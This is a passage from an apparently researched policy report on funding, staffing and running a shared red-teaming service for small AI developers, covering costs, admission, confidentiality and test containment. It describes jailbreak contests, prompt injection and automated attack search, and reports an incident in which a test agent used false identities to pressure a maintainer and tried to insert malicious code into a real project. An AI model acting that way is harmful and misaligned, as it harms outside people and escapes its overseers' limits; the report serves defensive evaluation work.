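Singapore also has a programme in which organisations bring their own applications. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance pilot in early 2025. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025), participants included Changi General Hospital, which checked an AI tool that deals with medical reports. In July 2025 IMDA followed the pilot with a "sandbox", a continuing programme for testing applications, which added AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection to the risks participants could test for.

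This is a better model for a shared service than a contest, because testing starts from a real product and the harm it might do. The hospital, though, is a large organisation that uses AI rather than a small developer. It is unclear how many small companies have joined, what they pay, or how much the sandbox has been used since it opened. If most participants are hospitals and banks, the programme would be evidence of demand for outside testing, but not among start-ups.

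The pilot led to a "starter kit" for testing generative AI applications. The kit covers four risks, which the regulatory news service MLex lists as invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that IMDA meant the kit for all businesses that build or use such applications. It also reported that pilot participants found it hard to narrow general risks down to tests for a specific situation. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout.

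A four-person company would have the same difficulty with less help. Another thousand companies can download the kit at almost no extra cost, but each would need its own hours with a subject expert, such as the teacher who helps test the homework chatbot. Governments may therefore be tempted to publish guidance and leave the testing to others.

The European Union has gone further in providing physical facilities. It co-funds centres where companies can test AI products for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities under realistic conditions, and it wants small firms to use them. These centres have equipment and specialists that a shared service would need. But testing whether a farm robot works in a muddy field is different from trying to make it break its rules, and it is unclear how much red-teaming the centres do. A European government should find that out before setting up a new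 body, along with what small firms pay and how many have used the centres.

### Who benefits from company programmes

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of outside specialists, who will join red-teaming where Microsoft's own team lacks knowledge of a subject, language or region.

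The gifts have no conditions attached. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for a lab studying AI safety, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. A lab could spend its gift on red-teaming a model it plans to release, so some academic developers may benefit. But Microsoft does not offer to test the labs' systems or those of start-ups. The second part of EXTRA brings outside experts to a team that already has more resources than any small developer.

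Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on its Arena platform in which people compete for money by breaking AI models. One contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute over about a month in 2025, targeted 44 kinds of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. They shared $171,800 in prizes. A small team at one company would have struggled to match this scale.

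Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a larger contest (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, *Fortune*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attacked AI agents as the scammer attacked the email assistant, but hid their instructions in places such as web pages and forum posts.

Reflection AI is a start-up, but not a typical one, since it can help to sponsor such a contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests for frontier developers, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. A small developer might learn about new attacks from the public contests, but they would not test its own filters, instructions or software connections.

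The Arena offers some evidence on whether spending more on safety makes models harder to break. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had spent far more on safeguards, lasted many hours, though skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. This account is Fredrikson's recollection, and his company sells testing. Like Scale AI's figures, it does not compare large developers with small ones.

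In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask of the whole field, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" For the research institute Data & Society, they interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They want the public to do more in evaluation than test systems that companies have already built. Their question applies to contests like the Arena, where sponsors gain thousands of hours of attacks on their models and most contestants can expect no prize. The public may gain safer models, but it does not choose which models or harms the contestants work on.

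NIST says that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped design the analysis of one Gray Swan competition and will receive data from it, including the attack strategies that contestants submitted. The centre plans to use the data to improve its security measurements. Small developers would benefit more directly if someone turned the successful attacks into tests they could run on their own products.

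Contests may also make it harder for a shared service to hire. Fredrikson says that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The Arena's community, measured by its Discord channel, has stayed at about 15,000 people, but only because Gray Swan worked to keep them. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginners practice challenges and training certificates, and it invites the strongest to do paid work on real systems. A shared service could recruit from the same group, but it would compete with companies that can offer $300,000 for a few weeks of attacks.

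## What would it cost, and who would pay?

Most of the cost of red-teaming is people's time. Software is cheap or free, and computing usually costs less than staff, so the price of a shared service depends mainly on how long each test takes and how busy the staff are. Since no service of this kind has published accounts, any estimate has to combine published figures for parts of the work with assumptions about the rest.

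### The work in one exercise

Ofcom worked out the staff time for a fictional exercise at a large social media service used mainly by children. The service wants to know whether a new chatbot that produces text and images will generate content about eating disorders. An AI specialist, an eating disorder specialist and ten technologists spend a total of 143 working days on it.

| Phase | Person-days |
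|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting aims and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

The attacks take 38% of the time, so faster attack software would leave most of the work unchanged. Ofcom doesn't put a price on the 143 days, and it leaves out the costs of computing and fixing faults. It assumes the company has never done this before, and it expects later exercises to cost less. Staff at a shared service would already have experience from other clients. A chatbot that only writes text would also take less time to test than one that makes pictures.

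Ofcom also collected figures on pay. OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 prompts in eight months. Both sets of figures are several years old, but at those rates an hour of expert time cost at least five times as much as an hour of general testing. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, instead paid outside hackers for each flaw they found. One of its safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers got past the filters despite knowing little about AI. A service could therefore save its specialists for planning and judging, and use cheaper testers for some of the attacks.

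### Software and computing

The Agent Security Index compared 16 red-teaming tools in November 2026. Ten are open source. Of the six commercial platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan, a plan at $149 a month and a plan at $1,499 a month. The most expensive plan comes to about $18,000 a year. A start-up has to ask the other five companies for a quote.

Ofcom estimates that its fictional exercise needs at least four A100s, NVIDIA chips widely used for AI. Renting four around the clock for a week would cost about $1,340, assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip. Ofcom adds that a model too big for one computer can raise the cost tenfold or more.

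These costs may not disappear soon, even though AI is quickly getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because developers kept moving to larger models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Running SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, cost thousands of dollars for some models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such bills burden small academic groups, especially those that want to compare many models.

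A shared service would have the same problem, since its clients will keep switching to newer models. Clients that stay with simple models won't see the fastest price cuts either. On one science benchmark, prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The type of product affects the cost even more. If testers make 10,000 attempts to break a chatbot and each costs 5 cents in model fees, the total is $500. If the product is an agent that browses websites and uses tools for several minutes, each attempt might cost $2, for a total of $20,000. These prices are assumptions, but they show why a service should not charge every client the same amount for computing.

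Software can also take over the search for attacks. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write attack programs, try them on a target model and keep the most successful ones. The programs it developed against small open-weight models also worked on several companies' models without further adjustment, so a service could reuse the results of one search for many clients. It is reasonable to assume that one search costs $500 to $1,000 in computing.

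Checking the results costs more. Yuan and colleagues had five people review 200 of the replies, and the automatic judge disagreed with the majority on 11.5% of them. If a search produces 1,000 apparent successes and an expert needs two minutes to read each one, the review takes 33 hours and costs $3,300 at $100 an hour, more than three times the cost of the search. It would also take at least two reviewers, because people often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing such content, according to an expert who spoke to Ofcom.

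### A worked example

The average cost of a test is F/n + c. F is the fixed cost of the service for a year, which it pays however many clients it has. The number of tests is n, and c is the extra cost of each test. Suppose that F is $12 million, for 30 staff and their facilities, and that c is $40,000. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The $40,000 might consist of:

- $15,000 for 150 hours of outside experts, such as a teacher or a pharmacist
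- $10,000 for computing and model fees
- $5,000 for secure hosting of the client's test copy and data
- $10,000 for experts and computing in the retest

The $12 million is close to what the US government would pay for 30 technical employees. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2026 that each one at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. With the 10% the institute adds for other overheads, 30 would cost $11.6 million. For outside contracts and computing, it allows about $2.1 million for a staff of this size, or $9,500 for each of 220 tests. The example assumes $40,000 per test, which would pay for more expert time.

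If each test takes six person-weeks, including one for the retest, 30 employees working 44 weeks a year can do 220 tests a year (30 × 44 ÷ 6).

| Tests a year | Fixed cost per test | Average cost per test | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $240,000 | $280,000 | $14 million |
| 100 | $120,000 | $160,000 | $16 million |
| 150 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $18 million |
| 220 | $54,500 | $94,500 | $20.8 million |

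The cost per test falls from $160,000 to about $95,000 because the staff are kept busy. With 100 tests a year, they would spend more than half their time without a client. A service with 14 staff could do 100 tests for about $96,000 each if its facilities cost proportionally less. A new service should therefore start small and hire as demand grows. A larger service does bring some savings that the formula leaves out, because it has a larger stock of tested attacks and enough work to employ specialists whom few clients need.

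The result depends heavily on the assumption that each test takes six weeks of staff time. Ofcom's fictional exercise takes nearly 29 weeks. If every test took that long, the service could do only 46 a year, at about $300,000 each. The example also assumes that all 30 employees carry out tests, but the Institute for Progress allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. If four of the 30 worked in support, capacity would fall to 190 tests a year and the average cost would rise to $103,000.

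Dropping the retest would raise capacity to 264 tests and cut the average cost by about $19,000, or a fifth, to about $75,500. But without a retest, a client can't tell whether its fix works.

Pay may also have to rise. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the skills for this testing could easily earn more in the private sector. If each employee cost a quarter more, about $440,000 instead of $350,000, each test would cost about $12,000 more.

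### Hiring two people instead

A developer could hire its own red team. Suppose a two-person team costs $600,000 a year, plus the same $40,000 per test for experts, computing and hosting.

| Tests the developer needs in a year | Shared service at full capacity | Two in-house hires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 | $640,000 |
| 4 | $378,000 | $760,000 |
| 11 | $1.04 million | $1.04 million |
| 14 | $1.32 million | $1.16 million |

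The shared service is cheaper than in-house staff for any developer that needs fewer than 11 tests a year. If the service had only 100 clients and charged them the full $160,000, the break-even point would fall to five. A company that updates its product every month might then do better with its own staff, who would also know the product well and could help fix it.

Most four-person start-ups can't afford either option, so their realistic choice is between a subsidised test and an afternoon with free tools. The comparison is more useful to a company of perhaps 50 people deciding whether to make its first security hire.

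### What automation would change

If automated attacks cut the staff time for each test from six weeks to three and added $1,000 in computing costs, the same 30 employees could do 440 tests at about $68,000 each. The cost per test would fall by only 28%, because the service would still have to pay the outside experts and host the client's product.

The saving also depends on finding another 220 clients. If the service still did 220 tests with the same staff, each would cost about $95,500, slightly more than before. It would have to employ fewer people or give each client more time.

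Even if automation cut staff time to a single week, a test would cost about $50,000, of which $40,000 would go to experts, computing and hosting. That $40,000 might also grow, because experts would have more to read if the software found more possible faults. Doubling the experts' hours would raise the cost of the $68,000 test to $83,000.

Automation may reduce demand as well. A start-up that can run a good automated search for $1,000 has less reason to apply for a full test. It might only want a few hours with someone who can tell it which results matter, which a service could offer as a smaller product. At the example's staff costs, two days of one employee's time would cost about $3,600.

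### Why national institutes cost more

Proposed government testing centres would cost much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of CAISI, which had a budget of $10 million in mid-2025. The enlarged centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

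Much of this money would go on security that most small developers don't need. The centre would have to hold a copy of a frontier model's weights to examine the model fully, and hostile governments might try to steal them. Some tests would use secret information about nuclear weapons. The proposal therefore includes a computing facility cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by other states. It would have 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the four in Ofcom's exercise. The centre would also carry out research and warn the president about urgent threats. The division that does red-teaming, among other duties, would have 25–35% of the staff.

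The maker of the homework chatbot has no weights to hand over, and a lab that has already published its weights doesn't need to keep them secret. Both might still give a shared service confidential instructions or pupils' data, and the service would have to protect its own list of unrepaired faults. Good commercial security is enough for that, without a facility that can hold off a foreign intelligence agency. A small company that keeps a very capable model private would be an exception, and the service might do better to refer that company to a national institute than to build such a facility for one client.

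The Institute for Progress separately estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version and $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests. The tests would cover risks such as biological weapons and hidden backdoors in foreign models. The institute expects that many of them could be used for years before they need major changes. If so, the government would pay to develop them once, and small developers could use any that it published. Red-teaming offers less of this saving because it is specific to each product.

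The US government's actual budget for CAISI is far smaller than either proposal. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. A loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason for the lower figure, which is that a House rule currently caps CAISI's authorisation at $20 million.

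Britain spends more. Its science and technology ministry planned £66 million (about $89 million) for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though it is unclear over how many years.

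| Body or plan | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Worked example, 220 tests (assumed) | $20.8 million |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| CAISI, White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI, full version (Institute for Progress) | $84 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025–26 | About $89 million |
| Enlarged US centre (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million, plus set-up |

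The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. Its budget per technical employee, a little under $900,000, is more informative than its budget per model tested, because the institute also does research and builds free tools such as Inspect. The enlarged US centre would spend between about $840,000 and $1 million per technical employee. The worked example comes to about $690,000 per employee at full capacity. It makes sense for a service without a high-security facility to spend less, but this estimate may still be too low.

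### Who could pay

A shared service could get its funding from public money, a levy on AI companies, client fees, or government vouchers for small developers. No AI testing body appears to be funded by a levy or vouchers, so the arguments for and against these two options rest mostly on reasoning rather than experience.

| Source | Who may be left out | Whom the service depends on |
|---|---|---|
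| Public grant | Nobody because of price, though some applicants may have to wait or be refused | Ministers and legislators |
| Levy on large AI companies | Nobody because of price | The companies that pay, and the government that sets the levy |
| User fees | Start-ups and labs that cannot pay | Clients, especially those that return often |
| Vouchers | Developers that do not qualify or cannot pay the remainder | The government, and clients who may go elsewhere |

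**Public money** can keep the service free for its clients, and it suits an organisation whose largest cost is salaries. But legislators can leave the budget unchanged for years while the work grows, as they did with CAISI. Budgets can also be late. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says that US science agencies are working under a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, 2026, and that their funding for the year is still undecided. A service funded this way could hardly promise a start-up a test in March. Britain's plan to 2030 offers more certainty, although DSIT calls its figures a guide and may move money between programmes. Governments can also use their control of the budget to interfere. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026.

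**A levy** would take the money from companies that can afford it. If ten companies, each with at least $500 million in annual revenue, split the $20.8 million equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, or at most about 0.4% of its revenue. The companies might object to paying for tests of other firms' products, but many of those products run on their models, so they would learn about flaws in the models from the tests. A levy would be safer than sponsorship because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a finding, though companies would still have a motive to lobby for a smaller levy or a seat on the board. A flat charge on every developer would be a mistake, since it would make start-ups pay for a service that exists because they have little money.

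**User fees** that covered the full cost would exclude most of the developers the service is meant to help. A start-up with $300,000 in revenue would spend almost a third of it on a $95,000 test. If all 220 clients instead paid $18,000, the yearly price of Enkrypt AI's most expensive published plan, the fees would cover only 19% of the budget. Fees also give the service a reason to please clients who might return. Organizations that buy AI products could pay some of the fees instead. The Institute for Progress notes that US agencies can already purchase evaluations from CAISI, though it considers this a piecemeal solution. Similarly, an education ministry could pay for a test of the homework chatbot before schools adopted it. This would not help products without a public buyer, such as a companion app.

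**Vouchers** would let small developers choose between the shared service and private testers. A voucher scheme needs a list of testers that the government trusts. A draft US bill described by Transformer would have CAISI license private auditors for frontier models, and a similar scheme could supply the list for small developers. A voucher has to cover nearly the whole price to be useful. With a $50,000 voucher, the start-up in the example would still owe $45,000 for a $95,000 test.

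With either vouchers or fees, the service's income would fall if it had fewer clients, but its fixed cost would stay the same. If it set its price at $94,500 expecting 220 clients and only 100 came, it would earn about $9.5 million and, by the cost formula, spend $16 million.

### Gifts from AI companies

AI companies may also offer help in kind. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative. The government is putting £100 million into the initiative's laboratory. A shared service might receive a similar offer, and free access to models would be useful. But computing and model fees make up only about $10,000 of the $95,000 cost of a test in the worked example, so the service would save about a tenth of its costs by accepting a gift from companies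 whose models it tests.

Public computing would avoid that conflict. The National AI Research Resource, which the US government started as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing and data. Roll Call reports that a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to make it permanent. A university lab could use such a resource to run thousands of attacks on its own model, but it would still need someone to pay a biologist to review the model's answers.

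Private donations could go through a separate foundation. The Institute for Progress supports a bill to create one for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so that companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects. The institute says CAISI would still need public money for its core work. A shared service could divide its funding the same way and refuse donations for its testers' salaries, so that no donor could threaten their jobs.

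### A mixed budget

A multi-year grant could pay the $12 million fixed cost, so that the service could keep its testers when demand is low. Clients could pay fees toward the remaining $40,000 per test, based on their revenue. A start-up without income might pay nothing, while a company with $20 million in revenue could pay the full $40,000.

If 220 clients paid $10,000 on average, fees would bring in $2.2 million, and the government or a levy would have to provide the other $18.6 million, or about $85,000 per test. The House bill would authorise only slightly more than $18.6 million for the whole of CAISI. A government that finds this too expensive could begin with seven staff and about 50 tests a year, which would cost roughly $4.8 million before fees at the same cost per employee. After a year, the staff would know how many weeks a test actually takes.

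## Who would be admitted, and what would they have to hand over?

Even a well-funded service might not find enough testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside evaluators of frontier models were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often share one connection to the model and reach its cap on requests before they finish. Good tests are also getting more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, about as much as a whole test in the worked example above.

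Lawrence Chan used to work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. He says testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." A shared service would have more bargaining power because its clients would be asking for help, so it could turn away a start-up that offered only two days for testing. But it would have to hire from the same small group of people as existing evaluators.

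METR has 35 staff. Its head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it can raise the money to grow but cannot find the people, even though it offers salaries of up to $503,000 (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). The worked example allows only $350,000 per employee, including overheads. Competition for staff will probably increase because Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators (Huo, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

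Consultancies may have some spare capacity. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates from online CVs that about 1,100 of the 3.27 million employees at 403 consultancies have strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The method can undercount badly, since it found only nine such people among Anthropic's 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms a three-day trial and recommended five, two with conditions. The task was to program a method for making a model forget data, so the trial doesn't show that these firms can red-team. Even the highly competent firms wanted an outside researcher to set the direction. A shared service might therefore hire consultants to build its attack software, but it would still need its own experienced people to plan the tests.

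Some clients don't need such rare skills. A teacher and a competent tester, for example, could do most of the work on the homework chatbot. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do audits part-time.

### Choosing from the queue

Suppose the service can start three tests this month and six developers have applied. The risk scores in this invented example reflect how badly the product could hurt someone, how many people use it, and whether the developer could withdraw it.

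| Applicant, in order of application | Risk (out of 10) | Can pay | First come | Highest risk | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-design app | 1 | $90,000 | Admitted | – | Admitted |
| Email assistant | 6 | $60,000 | Admitted | – | Admitted |
| Homework chatbot | 4 | Nothing | Admitted | – | – |
| Companion app | 9 | $10,000 | – | Admitted | – |
| Pharmacists' assistant | 8 | $30,000 | – | Admitted | Admitted |
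| University lab about to publish a chemistry model | 7 | $2,000 | – | Admitted | – |

Testing developers in the order they apply is cheap to run and leaves little room for accusations of favouritism. But it favours companies that have someone to fill in forms early, and the queue can grow until tests come too late. If 300 developers apply each year and the service can test 220, 160 will be waiting after two years, and a new applicant will wait almost nine months. The homework chatbot's maker, which applies two months before launch, would get its test long after children had started using the product.

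If the service sold places to the highest bidders, it would admit the interior-design app, which needs the test least, and leave out the companion app. It can still charge fees, as long as it chooses its clients before setting the fees.

A lottery gives each applicant a 50% chance of admission. Nobody can buy or argue their way in, but there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the three riskiest products will all get tested.

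Choosing by risk would send testers where they could prevent the most harm. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, came close to this in its first year by focusing on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. The same focus would exclude all six applicants here, so a shared service would have to judge how people use a product as well as how capable the model is.

It would also have to make that judgement before testing anything, mostly from what applicants say about themselves. Because applicants with high scores get a cheap test, a founder has a reason to make her product sound dangerous. Spending half a day checking the claims in each of 300 applications would take 30 working weeks, enough time for five tests. The homework chatbot, with its middling score, might never reach the front of the queue.

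A mixture would probably work best. The service could require every applicant to have a working version and an engineer free to fix faults, then give 90% of the places to the riskiest products and draw the rest by lot. The lottery would give the homework chatbot a chance and also test the scoring. If testers found serious faults in the lottery winners as often as in the high-scoring products, the service would know that its scores were not much use.

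### What the testers learn, and what the developer risks

Black-box testers can tell whether the model or the filter stopped an attack if the developer lets them switch off the filters. The homework chatbot's maker then knows which one to repair. Apart from the system's faults, the developer reveals little that a customer could not find out.

Grey-box access makes rare failures easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden reply once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who can only read replies need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, because 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If they can also see the probability of each next word, a single pass is enough to calculate how often the reply occurs, by multiplying the probabilities of its words. This works only for wording that somebody thought to check. Sharing the probabilities can also reveal trade secrets.

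Testers with white-box access can bring out behaviour that no prompt had triggered, but Charnock and colleagues warn that these testers might also reconstruct the model's weights. If testers are given a version without refusals, a dishonest one could use it to plan an attack on someone else, whatever their level of access.

Many small developers hold data that is more sensitive than their models. A homework chatbot's conversation logs, for example, would show testers how children use it, but the logs contain children's names and worries. The developer could remove identifying details or have a teacher write realistic conversations instead. Invented conversations are safer, but they will miss some of the odd things children type.

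A university lab may worry more about its unpublished research. If the service recruits academics part-time, one of its testers could be working on the same problem as the client. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies can carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The lab should be able to see the testers' names and reject a direct rival.

The test report also creates a legal risk for the start-up. Once it has a dated document describing how its chatbot explains long division wrongly, it can no longer honestly say it did not know, and a parent's lawyer might obtain the document in a lawsuit. If the service is a public body, journalists might also request the report under freedom-of-information law, so the service needs to tell applicants in advance what it could be forced to release. Some founders will therefore prefer not to know about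 their product's faults. The service cannot remove this risk entirely, but a record showing that the company fixed the fault within a week should help the company more than it hurts.

A lab that is about to publish its weights has less to hide. It mainly needs confidentiality for its paper and private training data, and during the weeks before release. It can also let testers retrain the model, which Charnock and colleagues consider especially valuable for models that users can modify. The lab cannot recall the weights once they are published, so the service should test the model before release or, if the service has no free place, tell the lab early enough to delay publication.

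### How to protect what developers hand over

The first protection is a contract, signed before testers see anything. It should list what testers may examine, how they may use the material, who else may see it and what happens if somebody leaks it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the contract also include a way to resolve disputes quickly. They want developers to promise not to train their models on the test questions, because a model that has learned the answers will look safer than it is. A shared service has to give its clients the successful attacks so that they can fix the faults. It should therefore keep some attacks back for the retest.

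Next, the two sides decide where to test. Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A four-person start-up lacks the space and security staff to host testers this way, so the service would more often run a test copy on its own machines and keep each client's files separate. It should hold as few models as it can, because a large collection would attract thieves.

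The service can then restrict what each tester can do with the copy. A tester who only needs to send prompts should not be able to download the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let testers run some grey-box and white-box tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which files each person opened.

Ideally, the equipment would prevent the testers from copying the model and the developer from seeing which tests they ran. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Engineers know how to build such systems, but companies seldom use them for testing. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI tried software from the non-profit OpenMined with enclaves on NVIDIA chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial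 use. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools still handle very large computations poorly and can require everyone involved to be online at once. Researchers also have to work out how much access each kind of test needs.

This gap matters less to the maker of the homework chatbot, which has no weights to keep private. A small company with a private model would benefit more from an enclave system, but it could hardly build one for a single test. A shared service could build one and reuse it.

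After the retest, the service should close the accounts, delete the test copy and any user data, including backups, and confirm this in writing. It will want to keep the attacks and a description of the faults, so the contract should separate that record from the client's own material. The contract should also set the rules for publishing any of it.

### Legal protection for testers

The service should get written permission from the developer of the model that the start-up rents, as well as from the start-up, because every attack on the homework chatbot also goes to that model. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI companies' measures against misuse can lead to suspended accounts or legal threats for people testing in good faith. The service should also use a separate account, because if it tested through the start-up's own account and the developer closed it, the chatbot would stop working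 for every pupil. One agreement with each major model developer could cover dozens of clients, whereas an individual start-up would have little power to negotiate one.

The law may not cover all of the service's testing. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law provides for security testing, and he wanted it to explicitly cover tests for bias and harmful output. Some places may have changed their laws since then, but a service that checks for bad medical advice or wrong answers about fractions should not assume that rules written for security testing protect its staff.

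Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a promise that testers won't face lawsuits or lose their accounts if they follow published rules, report faults responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Model developers could make this promise by contract before any legislature acts.

The service also needs some legal protection from its clients and from people their products hurt. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors who earn small fees but face large potential liabilities will avoid the riskiest systems, which would defeat the purpose of admitting the riskiest products first. But if the law excused everyone, an injured user would have nobody to hold responsible. It would be reasonable to hold the developer liable for its product and the service liable for its own carelessness, such as leaking a client's data.

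### Keeping the tests contained

A service that tests agents has duties to people who never applied to it, because an agent that can send messages or run code may do real damage during a test. Testers therefore use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes tools for building one.

AISI has since shown how a test can go wrong even at an experienced institute. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no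 evidence of real-world harm.

AISI staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing the behaviour, which had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected it because AISI had no system to monitor this test live. Mistakes in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude, in some runs, that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most testing by October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests.

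Other testers have accidentally let tests run outside their intended boundaries. Anthropic describes four incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude was connected to the open internet although it had been told it was in a simulation without access. A shared service would set up many more tests than one company's partner does, and each new client's product would be another chance to make this kind of mistake.

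AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, giving the agent passwords that expire quickly, and practising an emergency shutdown.

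The homework chatbot only writes text, so it needs few of these precautions. The email assistant needs a fake inbox, invented contacts and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test. Building these could add days to the test, and a small company may have only the live version that its customers use. If neither the company nor the service can make a safe copy, the service should refuse to test the product, however high its risk score.

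## Would the tests be good enough to rely on?

A red team that finds the trick with the error-filled essay has proved that the fault exists, because anyone can type the same prompts and watch the homework chatbot write the essay. The start-up learns much less if the team finds nothing, since the chatbot may be sound or the testers may have missed a fault. A shared service could therefore be very good at finding faults and still be unable to tell a school that few remain.

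### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the evidence in a clean result. Suppose a chatbot is either risky or acceptable. A risky one gives a harmful reply to a share p₁ of the test prompts, and an acceptable one to a smaller share p₀. A risky chatbot gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p₁. If the prompts are independent of one another, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. For an acceptable chatbot the probability is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

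[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If the ratio is 1, both kinds of chatbot are equally likely to pass, so passing is no evidence. If it is 0.1, passing cuts the odds that the chatbot is risky to a tenth of what they were.

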